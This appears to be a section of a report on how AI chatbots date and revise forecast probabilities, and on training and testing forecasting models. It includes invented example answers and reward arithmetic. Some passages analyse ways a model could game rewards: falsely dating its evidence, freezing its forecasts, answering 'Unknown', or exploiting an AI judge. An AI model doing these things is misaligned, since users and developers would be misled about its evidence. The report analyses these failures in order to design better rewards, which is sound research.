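Dating only the claims that could change makes an answer more readable than dating every claim, which would fill it with phrases like "as of January, Paris is the capital of France". But the model has to recognise which claims could change, and it can fail to, as ChatGPT did when it denied Nicolás Maduro's capture.

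A rule based on the type of claim would avoid some of this. The model would date every probability it gives about an unsettled event, along with the main facts behind it, such as the list of candidates and the polls in an election forecast. It would do this even if it had no reason to think anything had changed.

The date should also be in the same sentence as the number. The donor in the original example copied only "62%" into the memo, so a warning three paragraphs later would have been left out. A reader is more likely to copy the date with the number if the answer says "a 62% chance as of 31 January 2026". A calendar date also stays correct in a memo, unlike "currently", "the latest polls" or "two weeks ago".

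### Whether to give odds on contested events

Anthropic tells Opus 5 to be cautious about sharing opinions on contested political topics and to treat all candidates the same way. Giving a candidate's odds of winning doesn't conflict with this, because a forecast doesn't express a preference. Some users may still read a 62% chance of winning as an endorsement, and published odds might discourage a few people from voting, though the evidence for that is weak. A popular chatbot could also give millions of people the same mistaken number.

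Refusing also has drawbacks. The user may need the odds for a legitimate decision and can find odds elsewhere within seconds, perhaps on a site with a less careful explanation. When a model has fresh evidence, answering is usually better, as long as it would answer just as readily about the other candidate.

When the evidence is old, a milder version of the Opus 5 prompt's rule on doses of children's over-the-counter medicines would be enough for most forecasts. Under that rule, if Claude can't search the web or can't find the product's label, it gives no figure from memory and refers the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. For a forecast, the model could decline to give current odds but offer its old estimate with a date, or say what the odds would be under conditions the user can check.

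### The model's own estimate or a market price

AI products and search services can also show market odds. In November 2025, Google announced that Google Finance would include odds from Kalshi and Polymarket, with a record of how the odds had changed.

A market price has an exact time, and the user can look it up again later. Prices on busy markets are also about as accurate as the best models' forecasts, and more accurate just before an event resolves. But many questions have no market or only a thinly traded one, and a contract's terms may differ from what the user asked. For instance, a contract on Candidate A winning the popular vote is the wrong source for A's chance of taking office.

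A model that quotes a prediction-market price should name the market, the event the contract covers and the time of the price. If it also gives its own estimate, it should say whether it had seen the price first. Otherwise, a reader who sees 58% from the market and 60% from the model could take them for two independent opinions, when the model may have mostly copied the market, as GPT-4.5 did in ForecastBench.

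For example, an AI system might write, "Candidate A's price on Polymarket was 58 cents at 14:05 UTC on 20 September. My own estimate, which takes that price into account, is 60%."

### The parts of a good answer

An answer should state its **information date**. An answer from memory should give the model's measured knowledge cutoff for the topic. An answer based on search should give the date of the search and the dates of the main evidence, such as a July poll.

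**Resolution criteria.** A model asked who will win an election rarely needs to ask what "win" means before it answers. In a similar case in the October 2025 Model Spec, a user asks about colleges in Rochester without naming the state. The approved answer assumes New York and mentions that the user may have meant another Rochester. A model can likewise assume that the winner is the certified winner and say so briefly. It should ask first if the possible meanings have very different odds and the user is about to act on the answer.

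An answer should say how its probability is likely to change, based on the kind of event. Election odds can rise or fall, while the chance of meeting a deadline usually falls as days pass without news. Saying only "this could change" leaves out which pattern to expect.

A list of events that would change the odds is most useful when it includes dates and figures. The figures should be consistent with the current probability, as in the earlier example of the televised debate.

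An answer should name the specific facts the model didn't check, such as "I haven't confirmed that Candidate A is still on the ballot," so the reader knows what to look up. A general warning like "I may be missing recent developments" is less useful because it applies to almost any answer.

If the model revises a figure it gave earlier in the conversation, it should repeat the earlier figure with its date and explain why it changed, because different reasons call for different responses.

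| Why the figure changed | Illustrative wording |
| --- | --- |
| News | "I gave 69% on 20 September. It's now 55% because two new polls show A behind." |
| Time passing | "I gave 40% on 31 August. It's now 16% because 20 days have passed without a deal." |
| A different question | "The 69% was for winning the most votes. The chance of taking office is 64%." |
| A mistake | "I gave 93% earlier, but I had treated a July poll as current. The right figure was about 70%." |
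| No new evidence | "I gave 62% earlier and now get 59%. I haven't seen any news, so treat these as the same estimate." |

The earlier figure may also have come from a different model, since Claude's apps let users switch models mid-conversation. Anthropic warns Opus 5 that earlier messages reporting a different cutoff may be accurate. If a user switches from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5 with search off, the second answer's information date is a month older than the first's, so it would be wrong to present the second answer as an update.

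### Model answers

The example answers below use invented polls, prices and events. In each, someone asks a question on Sunday 20 September 2026. The model's training data ends in January, and its system prompt gives the current date.

**An election: "What are the odds that Candidate A wins?"**

| Version | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Without search, poor | "Candidate A has a 62% chance of winning. Please note that elections are unpredictable and my information may be out of date." |
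| Without search, good | "I can't give you current odds because my information ends in January 2026. Back then I'd have put Candidate A's chance at about 60%, but it could be very different after almost eight months of campaigning. I haven't seen any polls since January or confirmed that A is still running. If you turn on web search or paste in recent polls, I can make an estimate for today." |
| With search, poor | "According to the latest poll, Candidate A is 6 points ahead and has a 93% chance of winning." |
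| With search, good | "As of 20 September 2026, Candidate A has about a 70% chance of winning on 3 November, meaning that officials certify A as the winner after any recount. This is my own estimate from two polls. A led by 6 points in mid-July and is tied in a poll out today. The odds could easily move 20 points by mid-October, especially after the debate on 6 October. I found no market price, and I didn't check for legal challenges to A's candidacy." |

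The poor answer with search uses only the July poll, which the chatbot found on a page marked "Updated 18 September". Under the earlier assumptions for combining polls, a current 6-point lead would give A a 93% chance. Including the new poll lowers this to 69%.

**A ceasefire deadline: "Will the two armies agree to a ceasefire by 30 September?"**

| Version | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Without search, poor | "There's about a 40% chance, although the situation remains fluid." |
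| Without search, good | "My information ends in January 2026, so I don't know whether the armies are still fighting or have already signed a ceasefire. If they're fighting and no talks are under way, I'd put the chance of a deal by 30 September below 5%. If talks are continuing, it's perhaps 15%, and if both governments have announced a signing date, it's above 80%. Today's news should tell you which of these applies." |
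| With search, poor | "Analysts currently give a ceasefire by 30 September a 40% chance." |
| With search, good | "About 16% as of 20 September 2026, counting only a ceasefire that both governments announce by the end of 30 September. An analyst gave 40% on 31 August, but 20 of the 30 days have passed without a deal. Talks are continuing. If nothing changes, the chance will fall to about 10% by 24 September and 5% by 27 September. An agreed signing date would raise it above 80%. I searched only English-language news." |

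The good answer without search gives a separate probability for each situation instead of one overall probability, and the user can combine them with news that the model doesn't have. These probabilities could still be wrong, but missing the past eight months of news affects them much less than it would a single estimate.

**A share index: "What's the chance that the index closes above 6,000 on 30 September?"**

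| Version | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Without search, poor | "Given its strong upward trend, the index has about a 65% chance of closing above 6,000." |
| Without search, good | "I don't know where the index is now, because my information ends in January 2026. With eight trading days left and typical daily moves of about 1%, the chance is roughly 12% if it last closed at 5,800, 28% at 5,900 and 50% at 6,000. Check Friday's close to see which is nearest." |
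| With search, poor | "The index has a 28% chance of closing above 6,000. Markets are volatile, past performance doesn't guarantee future results, and this isn't financial advice." |
| With search, good | "About 28%, based on the close of 5,900 on Friday 18 September 2026. The index needs to gain 1.7% in eight trading days, and I've assumed typical daily moves of about 1%. A 1% rise on Monday would take the chance to about 40%, and a 1% fall would take it to about 16%. I haven't checked the weekend's news or what options prices imply." |

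The poor answer with search has the right probability and three true caveats, but the user can't tell which closing price it used or that one ordinary day of trading would move the probability by about 12 points. Anthropic tells Claude to mention that it isn't a financial adviser when someone asks, for example, whether to make a trade. That disclaimer serves a different purpose and doesn't replace a date.

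### Keeping caveats from becoming boilerplate

The good answers are longer than the poor ones, and users may stop reading caveats that appear every time. Developers already try to cut caveats. OpenAI's release notes for March 2026 describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. Anthropic wants most of each response to be the main answer.

Most of the caveats in the poor answers could be cut without losing information. "Elections are unpredictable" fits every election, so it can't help a reader decide which forecast to doubt. One way to find such caveats is to ask whether they would still apply in an answer about something else. "I haven't seen any polls since January" wouldn't apply to most other questions, so it belongs in the answer.

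The length of the remaining caveats should depend on how much the probability is likely to change before the user acts and how much harm a wrong figure would do.

| Illustrative question on 20 September | Likely movement | Stakes | What the answer needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A curious user asks whether a party will keep a seat it has held for 60 years | Small | Low | "About 97%, as of 20 September" |
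| The party asks the same thing before moving its staff elsewhere | Small | High | The date, the evidence and what the model didn't check |
| A curious user asks whether the index will close higher tomorrow | Large | Low | The date and a few words on how fast the odds move |
| An aid agency asks about the ceasefire before sending a convoy | Large | High | All the parts described above |

Users often don't say how much depends on the answer. The donor may not mention the memo, and a convoy planner may ask a question that sounds idle. Even the shortest answer should therefore include its date, which takes only a few words. When the odds are volatile, the model can add a sentence on how they are likely to change and offer more detail if the user plans to rely on them.

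The software around the model, such as a chat app, could print the information date beside every probability and keep it attached when someone copies the text. The model could then use its few sentences of caveats for things that a date label can't cover, such as the debate on 6 October.

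## Training models to date and revise their probabilities

Developers can use a system prompt to instruct a model to state the date of its evidence, but the model may omit the date or give a wrong one. They can change its behavior more thoroughly with reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's answers and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Forecasts can be scored against what happened.

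Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,120 questions built from news articles. Each question went through five steps:

1. The researchers picked a past date and used the news up to that date to generate a yes-or-no question, such as whether Candidate A would win.
2. The model received articles published by that date and nothing later.
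3. It reasoned in writing and gave a probability. It did this four times, and the answers could differ, for example 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%.
4. A separate model read later news and decided whether the event had happened.
5. A formula scored the four probabilities against the outcome. Training then made the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

If Candidate A won, the 80% answer would get the highest reward, even if the evidence supported only 60%. A single question can therefore train the model toward the wrong probability. Luck averages out over thousands of questions, but only some reward formulas give the right probability the highest average reward.

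### Choosing the reward

Suppose the evidence gives Candidate A a 62% chance. One possible reward is 1 point if the model's probability is on the correct side of 50%, and 0 otherwise. Another is 1 minus the squared error used in the Brier score.

| Stated probability | Average right-or-wrong reward | Average Brier reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 62% | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
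| 99% | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The right-or-wrong reward gives the model no reason to say 62% instead of 99%. The Brier reward is highest at 62%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the two for questions where the model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q = p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

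Some proper scoring rules fail in this formula. With a logarithmic score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An obviously wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Right-or-wrong training gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while the combined reward gave 62.1% accuracy and an error of 0.03. On six other sets of questions, right-or-wrong training raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, and the combined reward lowered it to 0.21. These results show that models can learn to state well-calibrated confidence on factual and reasoning questions with fixed answers, but the study didn't test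 forecasting.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tried an equivalent reward on forecasting questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. About 40% of the time, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence. This happened because an honest guess with a 5% chance of being right scores an average of 0.05², or 0.0025, hardly more than the 0 for "Unknown". When the researchers added a point for right answers, the same guess scored an average of 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

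GRPO, the usual method for comparing a group of answers, can make a model overconfident even when the reward is good, because it divides the rewards by their spread within the group. Suppose a model correctly gives an event a 62% chance. With plain Brier rewards, training pulls the answer up in proportion to 0.38 when the event happens and down in proportion to 0.62 when it doesn't. The event happens 62% of the time, so the pulls cancel out on average. Dividing by the spread makes both pulls equally strong, so the answer gets pulled up more often than down and drifts towards 100%.

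This happened in practice. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) found that 39% of a model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90% after standard GRPO, compared with 8% without the division. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the division made probabilities worse but the top choice was correct about as often, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

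### What outcome training has achieved

The 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues used 10,000 Polymarket questions and another 100,000 generated by software. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the company Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model, and scored it on questions that could have more than two outcomes. Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2 and aren't comparable with the other studies' scores.

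| Study | Model | Score | Before | After | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 14B | Brier | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1 0.202, Polymarket 0.151 |
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | Brier | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B 0.211 |
| Thinking Machines | gpt-oss-120b | Metaculus score, higher is better | 38.6 | 45.8 | Gemini 3 Pro slightly lower |
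| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | Multi-outcome Brier | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.624 |

Training clearly helps, and it can make a small model forecast as well as much larger ones, but trained models haven't matched markets. The 0.190 in the first row combines seven answers per question, which gives the model a small advantage over o1.

In the first three studies, the researchers collected the evidence before training, so the models learned to interpret news but not to find it. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a Qwen model do its own searches during training on 2,113 Polymarket questions. They report that it beat every leading model they tested, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. But answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and the market's prices scored 0.189. The drop in the model's calibration error, from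 0.185 to 0.128, is better evidence of progress.

Ye and colleagues also trained their model to search, and they had it forecast each event on several dates, which is closer to revising a probability. Their 1,028 events gave 3,965 forecasts, each scored against the final outcome. Training on several dates per event gave a score of 0.626, compared with 0.668 for one date (lower is better). The advantage of using several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Some of this advantage may come from having almost four times as many training examples, not from seeing the same event at different times.

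To find out what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues gave other models the articles it had found. These models scored 0.011 to 0.016 better than they did with articles found by the untrained version. When the trained and untrained versions read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Most of the gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

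A version that carried notes from one date to the next scored 0.630, no better than starting afresh on each date. Ye and colleagues suggest this happened because the model got no reward for writing notes that helped later forecasts. In theory, a model that gave the best probability on every date would also revise correctly, since such probabilities form a martingale. But real models fall short of this, and the reward does not compare one date's forecast with the next.

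Mantic's model gives a distribution over when an event will happen instead of a single probability. Software could use such a distribution to update the probability every day without running the model again. In the earlier ceasefire example, it could lower the 40% to 16% after 20 days without a deal. News would still require a new forecast, and Mantic uses the distribution only to get one probability for one deadline.

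### Training on market prices instead

Outcomes are noisy because an event with a 62% chance is recorded as either 0% or 100%, so even a perfect forecast looks wrong by at least 38 points. Levy tested how much this matters with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. A small model got about 75% right when training rewarded it for closeness to the true answer. When Levy replaced each answer with a random 0 or 100, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100, the model got about 65% right, no better than a model rewarded only for using the correct format.

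Training on the outcomes of real events also failed in Levy's experiments, because the models ended up answering 50% to everything. Rewarding them for matching Polymarket prices worked much better. After this training, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave forecasts closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted not removing GRPO's division by the spread of rewards. That flaw and the success of the larger studies both weaken the case against training on outcomes.

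*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) points out that training a model on market prices instead of outcomes reduces variance but adds bias. A price of 58 cents for an event with a 62% chance is only four points off, but a model rewarded for matching it also learns the market's mistakes.

### How back-dated questions leak

Training on past events avoids the wait for new ones, but knowing that a question has already resolved can reveal its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, a question from a set that had all resolved by January 2024. The question could not resolve to "No" before 2036, so the answer had to be "Yes". A model trained on many such questions could learn that distant deadlines mean "Yes" and then assign too high a probability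 to live events with such deadlines.

Questions written from later news have a similar problem. Chandak and colleagues told a model not to reveal the answers in the questions it wrote, but more than 40% of the questions they selected still gave the answer away. Training on the uncorrected questions made their forecasting model worse, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

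Search can also leak later information, even with a date limit. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the results were about US politics, although the date had no strong link to politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. One result had the wrong date. Another, an article about the Electoral College, probably ranked highly because of what people had searched for since.

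The order of training also matters. A question about who won an election reveals who won the party's primary, so Turtel and colleagues trained on their Polymarket questions in date order and used each one only once.

The model may also remember the outcome from its original training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) treats every question that resolved before the training cutoff as vulnerable to this problem, and *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that telling models to ignore what they know doesn't solve it. Ye and colleagues therefore used only events from after their model's public release. This is safer than relying on a stated cutoff, but it leaves few usable questions for a new model.

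*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leaked outcomes by training on questions that are still open. The drawback is that a question about an event 60 days away gives no reward for 60 days, and by then the developer may have released a newer model.

### Models that know nothing after a fixed date

Another way to prevent leaks is to train a model only on old text. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced ChronoGPT, a series of models each trained on text up to a different year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added versions that follow instructions. The 1999 version's training included no later text at any stage, so researchers can test its forecasts on more than two decades of events without worrying that it memorized the outcomes.

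*DatedGPT* (2026) takes the same approach and checks that it worked. The model trained on data up to 2020 gets steadily worse at predicting text written after 2020, as expected if no later text leaked into its training data.

The main weakness of these models is their limited ability. The first ChronoGPT study reported no loss of performance, but its main test was predicting share returns from news. The later study acknowledges that restricting the training text limits the model. In DatedGPT's share-return tests, the basic ChronoGPT model had no detectable predictive power, and models of this kind also did poorly in the FinDendro tests.

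A fixed-date model has an exact information date, which a developer could print beside every answer. That makes these models useful for experiments on dating probabilities, but someone asking about this year's election needs a model with recent knowledge.

### Shifting a model's sense of the present

In *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao and colleagues collected about 20,000 questions whose answers change over time, with the right answer for each year from 2000 to 2023. Llama 2 had training data up to 2022 but mostly gave answers that had been right around 2019. Fine-tuning it on answers from 2022 improved its performance for that year by up to 62%, even when the questions didn't mention a year.

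Fine-tuning can thus make a model use the newest facts it has, but it can't supply facts the model never saw. A model tuned to 2022 will keep answering for 2022 in later years. Fine-tuning also may not change everything that depends on the date, as van Adrichem and colleagues found with verb tenses.

*TEMPO* (2026) uses rewards to train a model to rely only on information available by a date given in the prompt. Training first penalises claims based on later information, and rewards good predictions only once those claims have disappeared. On share rankings, salaries and court cases, this reduced such leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. This measure covers only what the model writes. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that models' forecasts benefited from later knowledge that almost never appeared in their written reasoning, so the measure may miss some of the remaining leakage.

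TEMPO comes closest to rewarding a model for handling dates correctly, but it aims to make a model act as if it were in the past. A chatbot answering a live question needs to report how recent its evidence is.

### What outcome rewards leave out

One of Afifi and colleagues' examples shows the problem. On a simulated date of 11 June 2026, the trained model was asked whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June. Its second search was for Trump's position in the 2024 campaign, as if that election were still ahead. It then found an article from 21 April 2026 about current negotiations, raised its probability from 8% to 75%, and submitted 20%.

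The model's explanation cited the lack of any announcement by 11 June. But the newest source shown was from 51 days earlier, so the model had no evidence about whether anyone had announced a meeting in between. No meeting took place, and the forecast scored 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered the same question with 35%. It correctly dated its main evidence to 6 February 2026 but would have scored only 0.88. The difference in scores fairly reflects the probabilities, but training on outcomes alone can reinforce a false date whenever the probability given with it scores well.

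Predictions of volatility have the same problem, because a model gets the same reward whether it predicts that its odds will hardly change or that they could change completely.

### An illustrative reward for dates and movement

The reward below is this report's own untested illustration. The model gives a probability, an information date and a range that should have an 80% chance of containing the change in the odds over the next three weeks.

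reward = 1 − (p − y)² − 0.2D − 0.1W

The first part, 1 − (p − y)², is the usual Brier reward for a stated probability p and an outcome y. D is 0 if the stated information date matches the log of sources the model opened, and 1 otherwise. W penalizes a bad range. The weights 0.2 and 0.1 are arbitrary.

The false date in the Iran example would lower the reward from 0.96 to 0.76, while "based on reports up to 21 April" would keep it at 0.96. A newer date doesn't increase the reward, because a bonus for recency would encourage the model to exaggerate how recent its evidence is. The model still has a reason to look for fresh evidence, since this should make its probability more accurate.

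Only sources in the log that bear on the forecast should count towards the date of its evidence. Otherwise, a model could open today's weather report and claim that its evidence on Candidate A is from today. For a poll, the relevant date is the last day of interviews. Checking each claim separately would help, and *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) does something similar to find claims based on later information. When a model answers from memory, the log is empty, and the correct date is the model's measured cutoff for the topic.

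The developer records an independent reference forecast, such as a market price, on the day of the answer and again three weeks later. The penalty W is the width of the model's range for the change in that forecast, plus ten times the distance by which the change falls outside the range. Statisticians use this penalty for 80% ranges because a forecaster minimises it, on average, by leaving a 10% chance that the change falls below the range and a 10% chance that it falls above.

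Suppose changes in the odds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 17 points, roughly as in the earlier estimate for Candidate A.

| Stated range | Width | Average penalty for misses | Average W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Down 5 to up 5 points | 0.10 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| Down 22 to up 22 points | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Down 40 to up 40 points | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The model does worse if it makes the odds seem stable, and also if it protects itself with a huge range.

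The developer must compare the range with an independent reference, not with changes in the model's own forecasts. Otherwise the model could give 62% today, predict no change and repeat 62% in three weeks. Its range penalty would fall from about 0.06 (0.1 × 0.60) to zero, while ignoring three weeks of news would add only about 0.03 (0.17²) to its accuracy penalty, so it would score better by not updating. With an independent reference, repeating the old number still adds 0.03 to the accuracy penalty but no longer reduces the range penalty.

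In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun proposes rewarding a model for predicting its own next forecast, and rewarding its last forecast according to the real outcome. The aim is to get good long-term forecasts from models that optimize only for near-term rewards. Arun considers the final check against the outcome essential, because without it a model could give any numbers that agreed with one another. The example above also has a final check, but the incentive to freeze the forecast is stronger than the penalty for being wrong.

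An independent reference has its own errors. Prices in a thinly traded market fluctuate without news, which would teach the model to give ranges that are too wide, while a rarely updated reference would make them too narrow. Many questions have no market, so for those the developer would need a separate forecasting model that this training doesn't change. Mistakes in the reference would distort only the ranges, because the outcome still determines the reward for the probability.

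### Why a reward for caveats alone fails

A simpler idea is to reward a model for warning users that its information may be out of date. Suppose 30% of its answers rely on stale evidence, and each warning earns 0.1 points.

| Reward rule | Warns every time | Warns only when evidence is stale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 for any warning | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 for a warning on a stale answer | 0.03 | 0.03 |
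| The same, minus 0.1 for a needless warning | −0.04 | 0.03 |

Under the top rule, the model does best by warning every time, so users would learn nothing from the warnings. The middle rule gives it no reason to warn less often. Only the bottom rule favours useful warnings, but to apply it the developer must know which answers are stale, which again requires the source log and later news.

A reward for listing unchecked facts has the same flaw, because a model can always list more of them. One remedy is to subtract 0.02 points for each item and add 0.1 if the fact turns out to have changed in a way that affected the odds. Listing an item would then raise the expected score only if the chance of such a change was above 20%. "I haven't confirmed that Candidate A is still running" might be worth listing in an answer based on January's evidence, but probably not in one based on this morning's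 news. Someone would have to judge which changes had affected the odds, and if that judge were another AI model, the model in training could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

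## Testing whether a model dates its probabilities honestly

Suppose that on 20 September two chatbots each give Candidate A a 62% chance of winning. One adds that its evidence ends on 31 January. The other falsely claims to have read that morning's polls. If A wins, both get a Brier score of 0.144, because the score depends only on the probability and the outcome.

The score also doesn't adjust for when the chatbot gave its figure. Yang and colleagues found that forecasts score better close to resolution, so a model can look more skilful just because someone asked it later. Averaging over many questions doesn't fix this. Li and colleagues, for example, didn't separate markets by time since a model's cutoff.

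A tester therefore has to score the probability as it changes over time and separately check how the answer describes its date. Forecasters already have methods for scoring changing probabilities.

### Averaging the score over time

Forecasting tournaments often score a question every day it's open. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a tournament that used the mean daily Brier score, the average of the daily scores over a question's active days. A system that never forecast a question got the score for giving every answer equal probability, so it couldn't keep hard questions out of its results by skipping them.

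Averaging daily scores rewards timely updating. In the earlier ceasefire example, the chance of a deal within 30 days starts at 40%. If no deal comes, a forecaster who repeats 40% every day averages 0.16 (lower is better), while one who lowers the figure as the days pass averages about 0.06. If a deal comes on day 20, the forecaster who repeats 40% does better, averaging 0.36 against about 0.5. The average over many conflicts depends on how the tournament counts the days after an early resolution.

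Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, showed that the public site Good Judgment Open counted them badly. It averaged only over the days until resolution. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for a year and everyone can safely say 0% for the other 50 weeks. A forecaster who says p for the first two weeks has an expected score, where lower is better, of

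0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

The first two weeks make up the whole average if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if the event doesn't. The best answer for a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% is therefore 74%.

Dividing by the question's full scheduled length fixes this, because a day then counts equally whether or not the question resolves early, and the best answer is 10% again. In the ceasefire example, it also raises the expected advantage of updating the forecast, rather than repeating 40%, from about 0.02 to about 0.03. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had reported the flaw during an earlier US government tournament and the other participants had voted against correcting it.

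Even a proper score can encourage biased reports if forecasters value early rewards more than late ones. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) gives a formula for this bias. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening, including a 20% chance of happening early, and the forecaster values an early reward 50% more than a late one. The forecaster then does best by reporting 45%. The paper also presents strong evidence of this bias in data from a Metaculus tournament.

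Scoring a test before its questions reach their deadlines can bias the results toward "Yes", even if the model has no such bias. If a developer scores results in June, a question with a December deadline may already have resolved "Yes" but usually can't have resolved "No". A model that assigns "Yes" too high a probability will therefore score better than it should until the end of the year.

### Letting forecasters bet against each other

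A daily average also ignores the order of the forecasts. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) gives the example of Bob and Alice, who forecast a basketball game at the start of each quarter. Each says 80% twice and 50% twice, but Bob keeps changing his forecast to one Alice has already given. The home team wins, and both have an average Brier score of 0.145.

Beuoy has them bet against each other by the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of a bettor's money. The share of their cash that a bettor stakes is

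f = p − ((1 − p)/o) × (1 + w/b)

Here p is the bettor's probability, o is the profit per dollar staked, b is the bettor's cash, and w is what earlier bets will pay if the event happens. If all the bettors' cash adds up to 1, their stakes match at the price

m = Σpᵢbᵢ / (1 − Σpᵢwᵢ)

Bob and Alice start with $50 each and no earlier bets, so the first price is the average of their probabilities, 80% and 50%, or 65%. At that price, each dollar Bob bets earns 54 cents if he wins, and he stakes 43% of his money, or $21.43. Alice takes the other side. The table shows what their bets are worth at each quarter's new price.

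| Start of quarter | Bob | Alice | Price | Bob's money | Alice's money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 80% | 50% | 65% | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Second | 50% | 50% | 50% | $45.05 | $54.95 |
| Third | 50% | 80% | 66% | $45.05 | $54.95 |
| Fourth | 80% | 80% | 80% | $40.55 | $59.45 |

Bob has lost $9.45 before the game ends. Because the two agree in the fourth quarter, their bets cancel out and the result doesn't change his loss. A tester could use this method to compare models on an event that won't resolve for a year.

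Beuoy checked the method on a simulated game won by the first side to reach 100 points with a lead of two. In each row below, a correct model competed against a flawed one in 10,000 games.

| Flaw | Betting favoured the correct model | Average Brier score favoured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overreacts to the last ten points | 96.0% | 80.2% |
| Follows a variable with no predictive value | 74.4% | 58.3% |
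| Gives a side a 53% chance of each point instead of 50% | 55.1% | 49.9% |
| Gives a side a 50% chance of each point instead of 53% | 76.3% | 80.5% |

Betting is clearly better than the averages at catching needless volatility, though not always after a single game, as the last row shows. When the bettors carried their money over through 50 games, betting did at least as well as the averages in 108 of 110 comparisons between models with different fixed chances of winning a point.

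The betting method can miss stale forecasts. Alice gained $4.95 during the first quarter without changing her estimate. She may have foreseen how the quarter would go, or she may not have been watching and her old figure happened to be right. Two models with the same January cutoff could both output 62% all autumn and never bet or lose money. At least one side of the bet therefore has to be up to date, as a market price would be. Even then, the winnings show only which side's probabilities were better, and a model could win while giving false dates for them.

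### Traps in replaying past events

A live test can take months, so researchers usually test models on past events as if the outcomes were still unknown. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this method can fail, besides the leaks that affect training.

The way researchers selected questions gave away at least 3.8% of the answers in the set with the earlier question about Sudan, and at least 10% in another set. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which the tester could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test. This rule is essential for testing quiet periods, because dropping questions that are still open removes the cases in which nothing has happened.

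Questions written from news articles can be so specific that they give away the answer. One question in the Daily Oracle benchmark was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimate that over 90% of the benchmark's questions have this problem. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of its true-or-false questions correctly.

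A date filter doesn't reliably keep out later information, as the earlier search for "jan 6" showed. A fixed archive with reliable dates keeps out later pages, but a modern search engine may still rank the archived pages by what later became important.

A model's cutoff can also be unclear. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, and it normally said it didn't know of a meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly said they had met on 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers had reported the plan in October. But if a date in the prompt can bring out information the model doesn't normally give, a tester who changes the date may also change the evidence the model uses. Testers can avoid this by using events from after the model's release, as long as the system prompt contains no later facts.

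Rankings can reward models for gambling. If most questions depend on one election, a model that treats one outcome as certain has a good chance of ranking first, while a well-calibrated model has almost none. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing models over several separate periods.

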